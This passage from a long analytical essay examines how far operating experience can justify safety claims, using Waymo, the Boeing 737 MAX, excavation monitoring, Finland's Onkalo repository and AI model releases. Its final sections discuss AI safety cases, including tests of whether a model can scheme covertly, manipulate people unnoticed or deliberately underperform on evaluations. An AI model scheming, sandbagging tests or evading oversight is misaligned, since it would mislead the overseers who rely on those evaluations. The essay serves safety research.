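| Five times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| A hundred times as long | 89% | 95% | 99% |

With 90% initial confidence, 1,000 accident-free missions justify 95% confidence that the next 3,000 will also be accident-free. If they are, the total of 4,000 justifies the same confidence in the next 12,000. The total number of missions can therefore grow fourfold at each stage.

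Even 99% confidence is too low for a catastrophic hazard, and operating experience adds only a limited amount. If the next period is as long as the past one, the worst case is a faulty system with an even chance of surviving each period. It has a 50% chance of passing the first and then a 50% chance of failing in the second, so the risk of disaster in the next period is about a quarter of the initial doubt. To keep that risk below 1 in 10,000, the assessors would need an initial doubt below about 1 in 2,500, so most of the confidence has to exist before the system starts operating.

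How much further operation an accident-free record can justify also depends on how fast the fleet grows. If the fleet stays the same size, a year without accidents can justify five more years (for 92% initial confidence and a 95% target). If the company adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and a year without accidents justifies only about 1.45 more. In another calculation, a company doubles its production after five years, and the period covered drops from 7.2 years to 5.8. A regulator can use these figures to limit how fast a company expands. For a fleet of five vehicles that suddenly starts growing by ten a month after two years, the period covered drops to 10 months. If the fleet instead grows by three a month at first and by ten a month a year later, the period stays above 15 months.

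The calculation assumes that the system and its use do not change and that no accident happens. A single accident removes all the confidence the calculation has produced. Bishop and colleagues think this is right early on, when an accident would be a strong sign that the safety claim was wrong. It is less suitable later, because even a car that meets its safety target will eventually have an accident. They therefore recommend the method for the early use of ordinary driverless cars, and for the whole life of simpler vehicles in controlled places such as mines.

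### Does old evidence survive a change?

Littlewood's cautious approach was to restart the count of operating experience after every software fix. At the other extreme, a company might count every mile driven by any version of its product. If the assessors have good reason to believe that a change did not make the system worse, the old record deserves some weight, and conservative Bayesian inference can set a lower limit on how much.

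In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a driverless car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving, so the assessors are 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. They also start 80% sure that the car fails in at most 1 situation in 10,000 in either season, and want to claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 in summer. After 200 summer situations without a failure, they are 84.4% confident in that claim. Adding a winter record of 1,000 situations without a failure raises their confidence to 89.9%.

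Those 1,000 old situations count for as much as about 120 new ones. More winter driving soon stops helping, because the assessors' limited confidence in the comparison between the seasons caps how much it can count. The example also covers only an unchanged car moving to easier conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the car to future work, and their argument would not support a move to harder conditions.

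Old evidence can also lose value because people didn't record enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should intervene. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or raising a false alarm, and in a coarse log, unlike a detailed one, these failures look the same.

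A coarse log and a detailed log justify the same confidence until a failure occurs, after which they differ. In one calculation, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. Assessors with a coarse log then need roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to return to 95% confidence, while those with a detailed log need about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many. If assessors with a detailed log think a good monitor might never make one of the two types of error, no number of further successes is enough.

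More detail about a failure can reduce confidence because it rules out a comforting explanation. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed can suppose that it made an error that good monitors sometimes make. If the assessor then learns that it missed a danger, they may have to accept that a good monitor almost never makes that error. A company that keeps coarse logs can therefore be too optimistic even if it applies a cautious method to them.

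Salako and Muhammad's results hold only between significant updates or changes of setting. They also find that if successive decisions are not independent, confidence rises as a run of successes grows but eventually falls again, because a very long run may mean only that the monitor was operating in easy conditions.

### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo's driverless taxis have produced enough experience to test these ideas. Their injury crashes are frequent enough to count and usually limited in their harm. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports the company's own estimate that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026. That is 841 fewer, which implies about 185 instead of 1,026. The fleet drove about 50 million of those miles in the last three months, which at the average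 rate would mean about 34 injury crashes. If an update doubled the rate, the company could detect the increase within a quarter.

Minor crashes are more common. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 in federal records over six months, under a definition that includes any physical contact. David Harkey heads the American insurers' institute whose study also found Waymo's cars safer than human drivers, but he thinks current data collection is too weak for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*.

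Waymo had expanded in steps from one city area to another before it offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Pierre Kreitmann, one of the company's software directors, noted at the time that higher speeds make collisions more severe and that construction and police activity can differ on freeways.

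Construction and police activity then caused trouble. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes six incidents in Phoenix and seven cars that entered closed lanes near San Francisco, all in April and May 2026. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* and Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) describe the later events.

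| Date in 2026 | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Waymo pauses freeway rides | Permitted use, narrower |
| June | It recalls nearly 3,900 cars to correct the software | System |
| July | Freeway rides resume | Permitted use, wider |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction zone | Nothing yet |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing the traffic | Nothing yet |
| 11 November | California bars the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides everywhere | Permitted use, narrower |

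Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo has to show that its corrections work before its cars can return to freeways. The cars continued to run on city streets. The system of revision worked well in this respect, because the regulator acted on a leading indicator, before anyone died, and restricted only the use that was in doubt.

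The repairs worked less well. The November incidents happened despite the corrections made after the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo had also recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that federal investigators are now asking whether that update failed, because most of the violations came after it. On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, but it did not yet have a final remedy for the one on closed freeway lanes.

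A regulator could ask for a specific amount of evidence before accepting such a repair. Suppose cars running the old software entered 1 in every 1,000 closures they met (an invented figure). By the failure-free rule, cars running the new software would have to meet about 3,000 closures without entering one to give 95% confidence that it was any better. Miles on open freeway would not count. Neither would most of the 271 million miles on city streets, because they are little evidence of how the cars handle closed lanes at 65 miles per hour.

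### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is a harsher example, because the first clear evidence from service was a crash that killed everyone on board. The aircraft's new MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could activate it. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

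Boeing had evidence against this assumption. US guidance allowed about four seconds for the pilots' response, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic, as investigators for the US House of Representatives later found. If Boeing had treated the response time as an indicator tied to the "major" classification, that result would have been a breach years before the aircraft carried passengers. Boeing later raised how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. That change was large enough that the case should have been reopened, but key FAA certification engineers did not know about it.

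On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An extra pilot in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that moves the tail, and they landed safely. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that told pilots to use an existing procedure for a runaway tail motor. In December its engineers estimated that, without a permanent fix, about 15 more aircraft could crash over the life of a fleet of some 4,800. This estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, with no new restrictions on their use, while Boeing rewrote the software.

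The decision is easier to understand if the risk is calculated per flight hour. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean about one every 29 million flight hours. That is about 35 times the limit for a single catastrophic condition, which is too high to accept permanently. But only about 350 aircraft were in service. Over four months they would fly about 350,000 hours, with roughly a 1 in 80 chance of another crash.

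This figure was only as reliable as the assumption about pilots, which the crash had already put in doubt. Two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one had crashed. If only 1 crew in 100 fails to handle the fault, the chance that at least one of the two would crash is about 2%. The directive might have improved later crews' chances, since Boeing had not told the earlier crews that MCAS existed, but nobody had measured by how much.

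Suppose the assessors had been 90% sure of a rate of one crash in 29 million hours and had given a 10% chance to one in a million hours. Suppose also that the fleet had flown about half a million hours before the Lion Air crash. A crash that early is far more likely at the higher rate, so updating on it raises the 10% to about 66%. The chance of another crash within four months is then about 1 in 5. These inputs are invented, and it is easier to choose them in hindsight. Still, updating a modest initial doubt on one crash is enough to turn a risk that looked tolerable for a few months into a reason to ground the fleet.

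On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off the tail motor, as the directive required, but could not move the tail by hand at high speed. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after many other countries had done so. It allowed the 737 MAX to return in November 2020, with simulator training for pilots and software that compares two sensors and acts only once per event.

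## When later revision cannot make up for a weak initial case

Evidence from service corrected the 737 MAX's safety argument, but only after 346 people had died. For worse hazards, this suggests that the initial justification must provide most of the confidence in safety. The argument has three premises: the first failure is intolerable, no reliable warning comes before it, and nobody can stop the operation or undo its effects in time once trouble starts. If all three are true, evidence from operation arrives too late to protect anyone, however carefully the operator revises the case.

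### The price of learning by operating

In the earlier example of a new airliner, the assessors were 90% sure that the system was good. If it was bad, they expected it to fail on 1 mission in 100. After 1,000 missions without a failure, they had almost no doubt left. But a bad system is almost certain to fail at least once in 1,000 missions, so before the first flight, the plan to fly them carried about a 10% chance of catastrophe.

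| Missions without a failure | Doubt that remains | Chance of a catastrophe along the way |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | About 5 in a million | 10.0% |

The last two columns are linked. Leaving aside the tiny risk from a good system,

initial doubt = chance of catastrophe + (chance of no catastrophe × remaining doubt)

Operating the system therefore reduces doubt only by running a risk of catastrophe about as large as the reduction. Halving a doubt of 10% carries about a 5% chance of catastrophe, whatever the bad system's failure rate. If it failed on 1 mission in 10,000, the assessors would need a hundred times as many missions to halve their doubt, but the total risk would be the same.

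Bishop and colleagues calculate that assessors who are 80% sure of a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 need 1,000 accident-free missions before they can believe the rate is even as low as 1 in 10,000. That result rests on a worst case in which there is a 20% chance that the true rate is about 1 in 1,000. If that worst case correctly describes the assessors' doubt, there is about a 13% chance of an accident during the 1,000 missions.

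Drug developers deliberately accept some risk in first trials because few people are exposed. A first trial may have a 10% chance of causing harm, but to 50 volunteers instead of 5 million patients. Staged deployment limits harm in the same way, but it would not work for something like an engineered virus, which could spread as far from a small laboratory as from a large one.

### How far the premises hold

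People disagree about which failures are intolerable. The FAA classes the loss of an airliner as catastrophic, yet the industry survives each crash, and the 737 MAX is flying again. Passengers in effect accept that some lessons will come from accidents. The case for calling a failure intolerable is much stronger if it could kill millions or would destroy the institutions that were supposed to learn from it.

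Later revision can prevent a catastrophe only if people act on warnings in time, and often they don't. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They found the fault in time, with the reactor at only 9% power. Eighteen months later a similar sequence melted about half the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The same company had supplied both reactors, and one of its engineers had urged it to warn the other plants, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island's operators.

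Near misses can greatly reduce the chance that an operator discovers a bad system only through a catastrophe. Suppose that a bad system produces nine recoverable incidents for every catastrophe, in random order, and that the operator stops for good at the first event of either kind. The catastrophe comes first only one time in ten, so a 10% chance that the system is bad means a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the operator dismisses half the incidents as harmless, the figure rises to 1.8%. The calculation applies only if the incidents share a cause with the catastrophe, and some hazards produce no such incidents, as when the designers of Castle Bravo had no near miss with lithium-7.

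Stopping in time requires people to notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the harm develops. A reactor's control rods drop within seconds, but stopping is not always enough, because the fuel keeps producing heat for days. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down as intended when an earthquake struck in March 2011, but three cores melted after a tsunami knocked out their cooling.

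Revision can therefore protect people only when the first failure is small enough to bear, or when a warning comes first and somebody can act on it in time. In the second situation, the operator needs both the warning and the power to stop, since one is of little use without the other.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer by taking many small risks, finding out what goes wrong and recovering. He thought that requiring a guarantee of safety before any trial would block the discoveries that reduce larger dangers.

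Wildavsky's *Anticipation versus Resilience* contrasts preventing predicted hazards, as when a government bans a drug, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear. His example of resilience is an industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases. He considers resilience inferior only when people know which hazard is coming, when it will come, which remedy will work and how much of it to use, and then act on that knowledge. People seldom know that much, and money they spend on the wrong hazard is not available for the real one.

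Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". The accident supports him in one respect. It led American nuclear companies to change their training, control rooms and exchange of information, and it caused no confirmed deaths. But they could learn from it safely only because people had anticipated a serious accident and given the plant a containment building, which kept in most of the radioactivity.

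Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) write that a society that sees its surroundings as so precarious that the slightest error could spread into catastrophe would have to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. They were writing about perceptions of danger, which they suspected people often exaggerate. Still, their condition for anticipating a difficulty, that society could not recover from it, is the right one for a catastrophic hazard.

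His argument also applies to the harm caused by waiting, which safety cases rarely cover. Suppose a new technology would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 1% chance of killing a million people, and two years of further analysis would cut that chance to 0.1%. The delay would lead to 2,000 deaths that the technology could have prevented, but it would avoid 9,000 expected deaths from the disaster, so it is worthwhile. If the disaster would kill only 100,000 people, the delay would avoid 900 expected deaths and so do more harm than good. In this invented example, further work on the initial case is justified when the disaster is very large and the analysis lowers the risk. If the analysis doesn't lower the risk, the delay loses lives without any benefit.

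### Initial analyses that proved wrong

Another objection is that initial analyses have a poor record. The designers of Castle Bravo, the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case and Boeing's engineers all got something important wrong beforehand. Bishop and colleagues add Fukushima, but note that carefully made safety claims usually turn out not to be very dangerously wrong. If analysts make such mistakes even when they know the stakes, relying on their initial analyses may seem unwise.

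But the mistakes do not make evidence from operation arrive any sooner. They are a reason to build backup claims, safety margins and limits on harm into the initial case, and to refuse the case if these are missing. Revision also does not have to wait for evidence from operation. The Fukushima plant had defences against a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the wave that hit it was about 15 metres high. In 2008 the operator's engineers, using a newer assessment of earthquake risk, had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. The company asked for further study and built no new defences. It could have revised the case on the basis of that calculation, without waiting for an accident or exposing anyone to harm.

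A revision based on new analysis, laboratory work or an accident elsewhere does not require the exposure shown in the table above. The strongest argument for initial justification applies only to evidence that an operator gets by exposing people to the hazard.

### Releasing the practices early

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for releasing practices for managing AI risk early and then iterating on them. His main example is the if-then commitment, in which a company promises to apply certain safeguards if its model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability.

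Regulators of nuclear plants can concentrate on a limited set of risks, such as damage to the reactor core. Karnofsky points out that AI presents a broader and vaguer set, with no past incidents from which to estimate frequencies. To learn how far AI could help someone make a biological weapon, a company would have to ask which weapons, which people and which steps. Solid answers may not be available until there are models that clearly pose the danger, "at which point the risks may be significant". Research alone could take decades to produce mature practices. He therefore wants companies to publish rough commitments, use them and improve them as problems appear, much as they develop their products. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their commitments, and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them.

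This is sound while the models are too weak to cause the catastrophe. Trying out a faulty commitment on a harmless model does little harm, and the company may discover that its tests take too long or that staff interpret a threshold in different ways. It will probably not discover that the threshold is in the wrong place, since only a dangerous model, or very good analysis, would reveal that. Once models are dangerous, revising practices by trial and error could itself cause the catastrophe.

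The number of revisions is a poor measure of progress by itself, since a company can revise a commitment by weakening it. Critics who follow Karnofsky's advice would also have to check whether each revision strengthened or weakened the commitment.

### Peck's observational method

Ground engineers have long worked with a disciplined form of revision. Soil varies from place to place, and a few boreholes reveal only part of it. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *What is the observational method?* traces the method's wide recognition to a 1969 lecture by Ralph Peck, an American soil engineer. The engineers proceed as follows:

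1. They investigate the site well enough to estimate the most probable conditions and the worst ones consistent with the data.
2. They design for the most probable conditions.
3. They choose quantities to measure, such as the load on a support, and calculate what these should be under both sets of conditions.
4. They decide in advance what to do about every foreseeable significant deviation.
5. They measure as they build, and change the design when the measurements call for it.

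Suppose steel struts hold apart the walls of a deep excavation (the numbers are invented). The engineers expect a load of 1,000 kilonewtons on each strut, but it could reach 2,000. They install struts that can take 1,500, measure the loads every day and keep spare struts on the site. If a load reaches 1,200, workers fit a second strut beside the first, which takes two days. If loads rise by at most 50 a day, the engineers have six days before the strut reaches its limit, so the plan works. It would not work if the spares took three weeks to arrive, or if the soil were such that the load could jump from 1,100 to 1,600 overnight.

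Peck held that the method applies only if the builders can alter the design during construction. In his view, if the engineers cannot devise a response to some foreseeable deviation, they must design for the worst conditions from the beginning, however improbable. He considered failing to choose the responses beforehand perhaps the most serious blunder in using the method.

The Institution of Civil Engineers notes that engineers can plan the observational method from the start to avoid overdesign, although people often take it for a reaction to unforeseen events. The planned version is a compromise between anticipation and trial and error. Engineers save money by not designing for the worst case everywhere, but they still have to analyse the worst case before they dig. The initial case must also provide evidence that the measurements will give warning in time for the planned response to work.

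The people who run the plan can also cause it to fail. In April 2004 an excavation for a railway tunnel in Singapore collapsed and killed four people, although engineers had been monitoring it. The walls had earlier moved beyond their design limits, and the contractor had recalculated and raised the limits.

### A nuclear waste repository

Karl Terzaghi, the founder of modern soil mechanics, had called this way of working "learn-as-you-go". A brief from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, uses the same phrase for "adaptive staging", a proposal for burying nuclear waste. The National Research Council's *One Step at a Time* (2003) gives the full proposal. The US Department of Energy requested the report while planning a repository for 70,000 tonnes of waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

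In the more common linear staging, managers follow a fixed path to a fixed end point and review mainly costs and schedules at each milestone. In adaptive staging, they review the safety case between stages, publish their findings, consult the public and consider going back a stage. These reviews are meant partly to prevent drift through many small decisions, each reasonable on narrow grounds. The Council advised the department to start with a conservative design, place simulated waste first and then a small fraction of the real waste, and show that workers could remove it.

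The Council still wanted a safety case for the complete repository before the first stage. Even if the programme began with a small pilot, it wrote, the department should present an analysis based on the full inventory. Workers can learn from a pilot how to handle waste packages, but it provides very little evidence about the thousands of years after closure. The Council observed that nobody would know whether the repository had succeeded until those years had passed. It also doubted that organisations stay stable for the decades or centuries such a programme needs, and it admitted that its approach was "untried". The United States never opened Yucca Mountain, so the proposal was not tested there.

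Finland is closer to one. The company Posiva has built a repository called Onkalo more than 400 metres down in the bedrock of Olkiluoto island. It will hold spent uranium fuel from the country's reactors in copper-shelled iron canisters surrounded by clay. Posiva applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021, and the ministry asked STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, for an opinion by the end of 2023. STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* explains part of the delay that followed. Posiva had replaced the clay in its original plans and then had to show how the new clay would perform over at least tens of thousands of years. This revision caused delay but exposed nobody to radiation, because there was no fuel underground.

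The Finnish regulator, STUK, concluded in August 2026 that Posiva's repository for spent nuclear fuel met the safety requirements (*Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle*). STUK and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000. According to Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland’s Onkalo repository* (2026), Posiva drilled the first hole for a canister of real fuel later that month. The government granted the licence in October, the first in the world for such a repository. According to dpa-AFX's *Finnische Regierung gibt grünes Licht für Atommüll-Endlager* (2026), STUK still had to inspect the facility before operation could begin, and Posiva had no exact start date.

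STUK proposed that Posiva carry out its first periodic safety review and update the long-term safety case within ten years of the licence. OKDIARIO's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026) gives the planned disposal rate as at most 60 canisters a year, out of about 3,300. At most about 600 canisters, or 18%, would therefore be underground by the review. STUK's project manager expects the early years to provide the first practical experience of the plans and methods, and wants Posiva to learn from it.

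That experience can reveal bad welds, badly placed clay or unexpected water in the tunnels in time to protect the canisters still above ground, but it cannot confirm the long-term claim. If workers placed 60 canisters a year for ten years, they would accumulate about 3,000 canister-years of experience. Even if no canister failed, the failure-free rule would support a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 per canister per year, at 95% confidence. At that rate, nearly every canister would fail within 10,000 years. Even this limit is optimistic, because the rule assumes a constant failure rate, while corrosion could take centuries to get through the copper.

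The long-term case therefore depends on laboratory tests, knowledge of the rock and comparisons with nature, such as copper that has survived underground for millions of years. Later scientists can revise the case while workers can still retrieve the canisters, though retrieval gets harder as more tunnels are sealed. After closure in the next century, the barriers have to work without human intervention. A few leaking canisters would probably cause slow local contamination and not a mass disaster, so the repository is a milder hazard than its lifetime suggests. Still, it clearly shows that operating experience can be useful for one claim in a safety case and nearly worthless for another.

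### An experiment that runs once

When an experiment is irreversible and happens only once, there is no later stage in which to revise its safety case. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reaction could produce it, so the reaction would die out. Colleagues could challenge this calculation before the test. A written report followed in 1946, too late to affect the test.

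Experimenters often propose to increase the energy in small steps. This gives warning if the danger grows gradually and shows itself early, but not if it appears suddenly at an unknown threshold. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a threshold somewhere in the planned range, equally likely to lie in each of ten steps. Each step then carries a risk of about 0.1%, and completing all ten still carries a 1% risk. Stopping halfway would halve the risk, but only by giving up half the planned range.

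Events that have already happened elsewhere provide better evidence, as the collider physicists found with cosmic rays. An experiment, unlike most technology, can also usually wait. If the benefit is knowledge that will be just as valuable in five years, waiting for further independent checks loses little, and Wildavsky's objection to delay is much weaker.

### Publishing an AI model's weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or switch the model off, but once it publishes them, it cannot recall the copies people make. Limiting who receives the weights may not help for long. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone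 had posted them publicly.

Once a developer publishes a model, users run it on their own machines, so the developer no longer sees most of the near misses that would prompt it to revise the safety case. If it does find a dangerous flaw, it can improve its next model and publish a corrected version of this one, but it cannot stop people who want the flawed version from keeping it.

The initial case also has to cover more than the developer tested. Users can remove the model's refusals by training it further, connect it to new tools and apply techniques that nobody has invented yet. A developer may have served a model for a year without a serious incident while using filters, monitoring and the power to ban users. That record is weak evidence about the same model without those safeguards, just as Waymo's miles on city streets are weak evidence about closed freeway lanes.

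Developers can still stage releases across versions. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, from the smallest in February to the full model in November, and looked for misuse between releases. Each release was irreversible, but the smaller versions could do less harm, so OpenAI could use experience with one to decide whether to release the next. This approach is reasonable if ability rises in small steps and misuse appears within months. It fails if the next version has a dangerous ability that the previous one lacked, or if an attacker needs two years to use what is already public.

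Supporters of publication can answer that outside researchers find and fix flaws that a company would miss, and that one more release adds little risk if similar models are already available. Both arguments belong in the initial case, where critics can check them before the release. If every developer relies on the second argument, though, the most capable public model can become steadily more dangerous without anyone having justified the total risk.

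### When revision may carry weight

The cases differ in whether a sign of trouble arrives early and whether anyone can still respond.

| Case | Early sign of trouble | Ability to respond | What revision can protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excavation with spare struts | Rising loads, days ahead | Workers fit more struts | The excavation itself |
| Onkalo before closure | For faults in handling and construction, but hardly any for slow corrosion | Change the method, or retrieve canisters at growing cost | Later canisters, and some earlier ones |
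| Single experiment | None, if the danger has a sudden threshold | None after the start | Nothing, unless it comes before the start |
| Published AI weights | Few, because users run their own copies | Almost none | Later models |

If the first failure would be intolerable, revision may carry weight only under these conditions:

- The operator has identified a measurable sign that would appear before the harm.
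- The time to notice it, decide and respond is shorter than the time the harm takes to develop.
- The system, or its effects, can still be changed at that point.
- The operator has chosen the response beforehand, tested it and given somebody the authority to order it.
- The next stage is small enough that the sign would appear before many people depend on the system.

An operator can roughly estimate how much later revision reduces the risk. Suppose the assessors are 90% sure of the safety claim and cautiously assume that, if it is false, a catastrophe will follow unless someone intervenes. Without revision, the risk is 10%. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that a warning sign appears in time, a 90% chance that staff then recognise it and a 90% chance that they then stop the system. All three happen about 73% of the time, so revision fails about 27% of the time, leaving a risk of about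 2.7%.

To reduce the risk to 1 in 1,000 with the same monitoring and response, the assessors would need initial doubt of about 0.37%, or 99.63% confidence in the original claim. Or they could keep their 10% doubt and show that the monitoring and response together work 99% of the time. But the evidence for that figure, from drills, measurements and earlier systems, also has to exist before operation begins, so an operator who relies on revision must justify that reliance in the initial case.

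## Arguing that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability

The most direct way to justify a system before it runs is to show that it could not cause a catastrophe. Nobody can argue this for a large reactor, which always holds enough radioactive material to contaminate a region. But an AI model may be too weak to do serious harm whatever anyone asks of it, in which case its developer does not have to rely on monitoring, a quick response or the model's good behaviour. In 2024 frontier AI developers mostly defended their models this way, often without stating the argument.

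Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed.
- Control: the model might be able to cause one, but the restrictions around it prevent this.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended.
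- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the model to be safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as models became more powerful. They thought developers could already run tests for dangerous abilities, and that these tests could give strong evidence, but that the inability argument would fail for very useful models. A model that could do half the paid mental work in a large economy could probably also do some dangerous things, such as copying itself across the internet and earning enough to pay its running costs.

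### From a threat to a test

Suppose that a developer wants to show that its model cannot help anyone attack a power grid. Testers cannot try this on a real grid, so they work indirectly:

1. They set out a threat model, which states who might do the harm, by what means and against what target.
2. They choose a proxy task, a safe task that calls for the same skills.
3. They show that the model fails the task, and argue that a model that fails it could not do the harm.
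4. They show a margin, meaning that the model falls so far short that better prompting and tools would not close the gap.
5. They state the period for which the claim will hold.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, drew up such an argument for cyberattacks. In outline, it runs as follows:

- Claim: the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it
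  - Claim: it poses no unacceptable risk through known kinds of attack
    - Threat model: the model does not enable a technical non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice
      - Proxy tasks: one set of exercises in finding flaws and another in exploiting them
      - Evidence: the model's scores, in several test set-ups
      - Side claims: the exercises predict real attacks, the pass marks are right, and the testers drew out the model's full ability
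  - Claim: it poses no unacceptable risk through new kinds of attack
    - Evidence: plans to monitor for such attacks, revise the case and take the model offline

Only the first branch is an inability argument. The second is the detection-and-response claim on which Barrett and colleagues tried out their confidence calculation.

The exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. They are easy to mark because the solver either finds the string or does not. To set the pass mark, testers measure how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. They then test the model working alone, with some human help, and as an assistant to people. They test it alone because a technically skilled attacker could build it into an automatic agent that does more than a novice could get from a conversation.

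Goemans and colleagues suggest concentrating on the easiest threats, since a model that cannot carry those out is unlikely to carry out harder ones. This assumes that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for models as for people. A model that stumbles over a file format in a beginner's exercise might find a flaw that few experts would.

One 2024 sketch leaves its top claim without a number, on the view that a probability would suggest a precision nobody can yet achieve. Another, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divides the claim into a series of red lines, one for each dangerous ability. It does not claim that such a case would be sound, even for the next few models.

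### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

Scheming is a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. In a 2025 safety case that outsiders later reviewed, Google DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. The company argued that a scheming model under ordinary workplace oversight could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can use. It then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

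Google DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The model did poorly on the stealth tests that most directly measured sustained concealment, and it did not reliably pass the awareness tests. One stealth test was less reassuring, because models swayed people's decisions unnoticed 35% to 56% of the time. Google DeepMind warned that its human comparison groups were small and noisy.

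*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model lacked the abilities these tests measured, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests gave real support and that two others were weak evidence against the claim. They counted the eleven awareness tests as about three distinct tests, because nine of them measured the same skill, noticing that something in the model's own set-up was blocking its task.

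They also compared the case with what engineers in older industries would expect to see.

| Expected in a safety case | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| A defined system: the model with its software, tools, users and overseers | Descriptions of the models and tests, but no defined deployment system |
| Hazards rated for severity and probability | Three kinds of sabotage described in prose, with no ratings |
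| Targets for risk, and for confidence in the evidence | None |
| Conditions that would trigger a new evaluation | None, only an informal statement that the case covers "immediate successors" within four months |

These omissions matter less if Google DeepMind meant the case as research, and the reviewers said that the case explained its argument more clearly than most public justifications for releasing a model. But the missing system description affects the conclusion, because the tests mainly examined the model by itself. A deployed model has instructions, tools and sometimes a memory of earlier sessions, and these could give it information that it had to work out in the awareness tests.

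For the same reason, the reviewers objected to a case that required the model to lack only one of the two abilities, awareness or stealth. A model with little awareness could be told what it needs to know, and a model with little stealth could do harm openly if staff went along with it. The reviewers wanted the case to show that the model lacked both. The either-or form resembles a reactor with two shutdown channels that a single fault can disable. If the testers prompted the model badly, or if it deliberately did badly, both sets of results would look reassuring.

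### Drawing out the full ability

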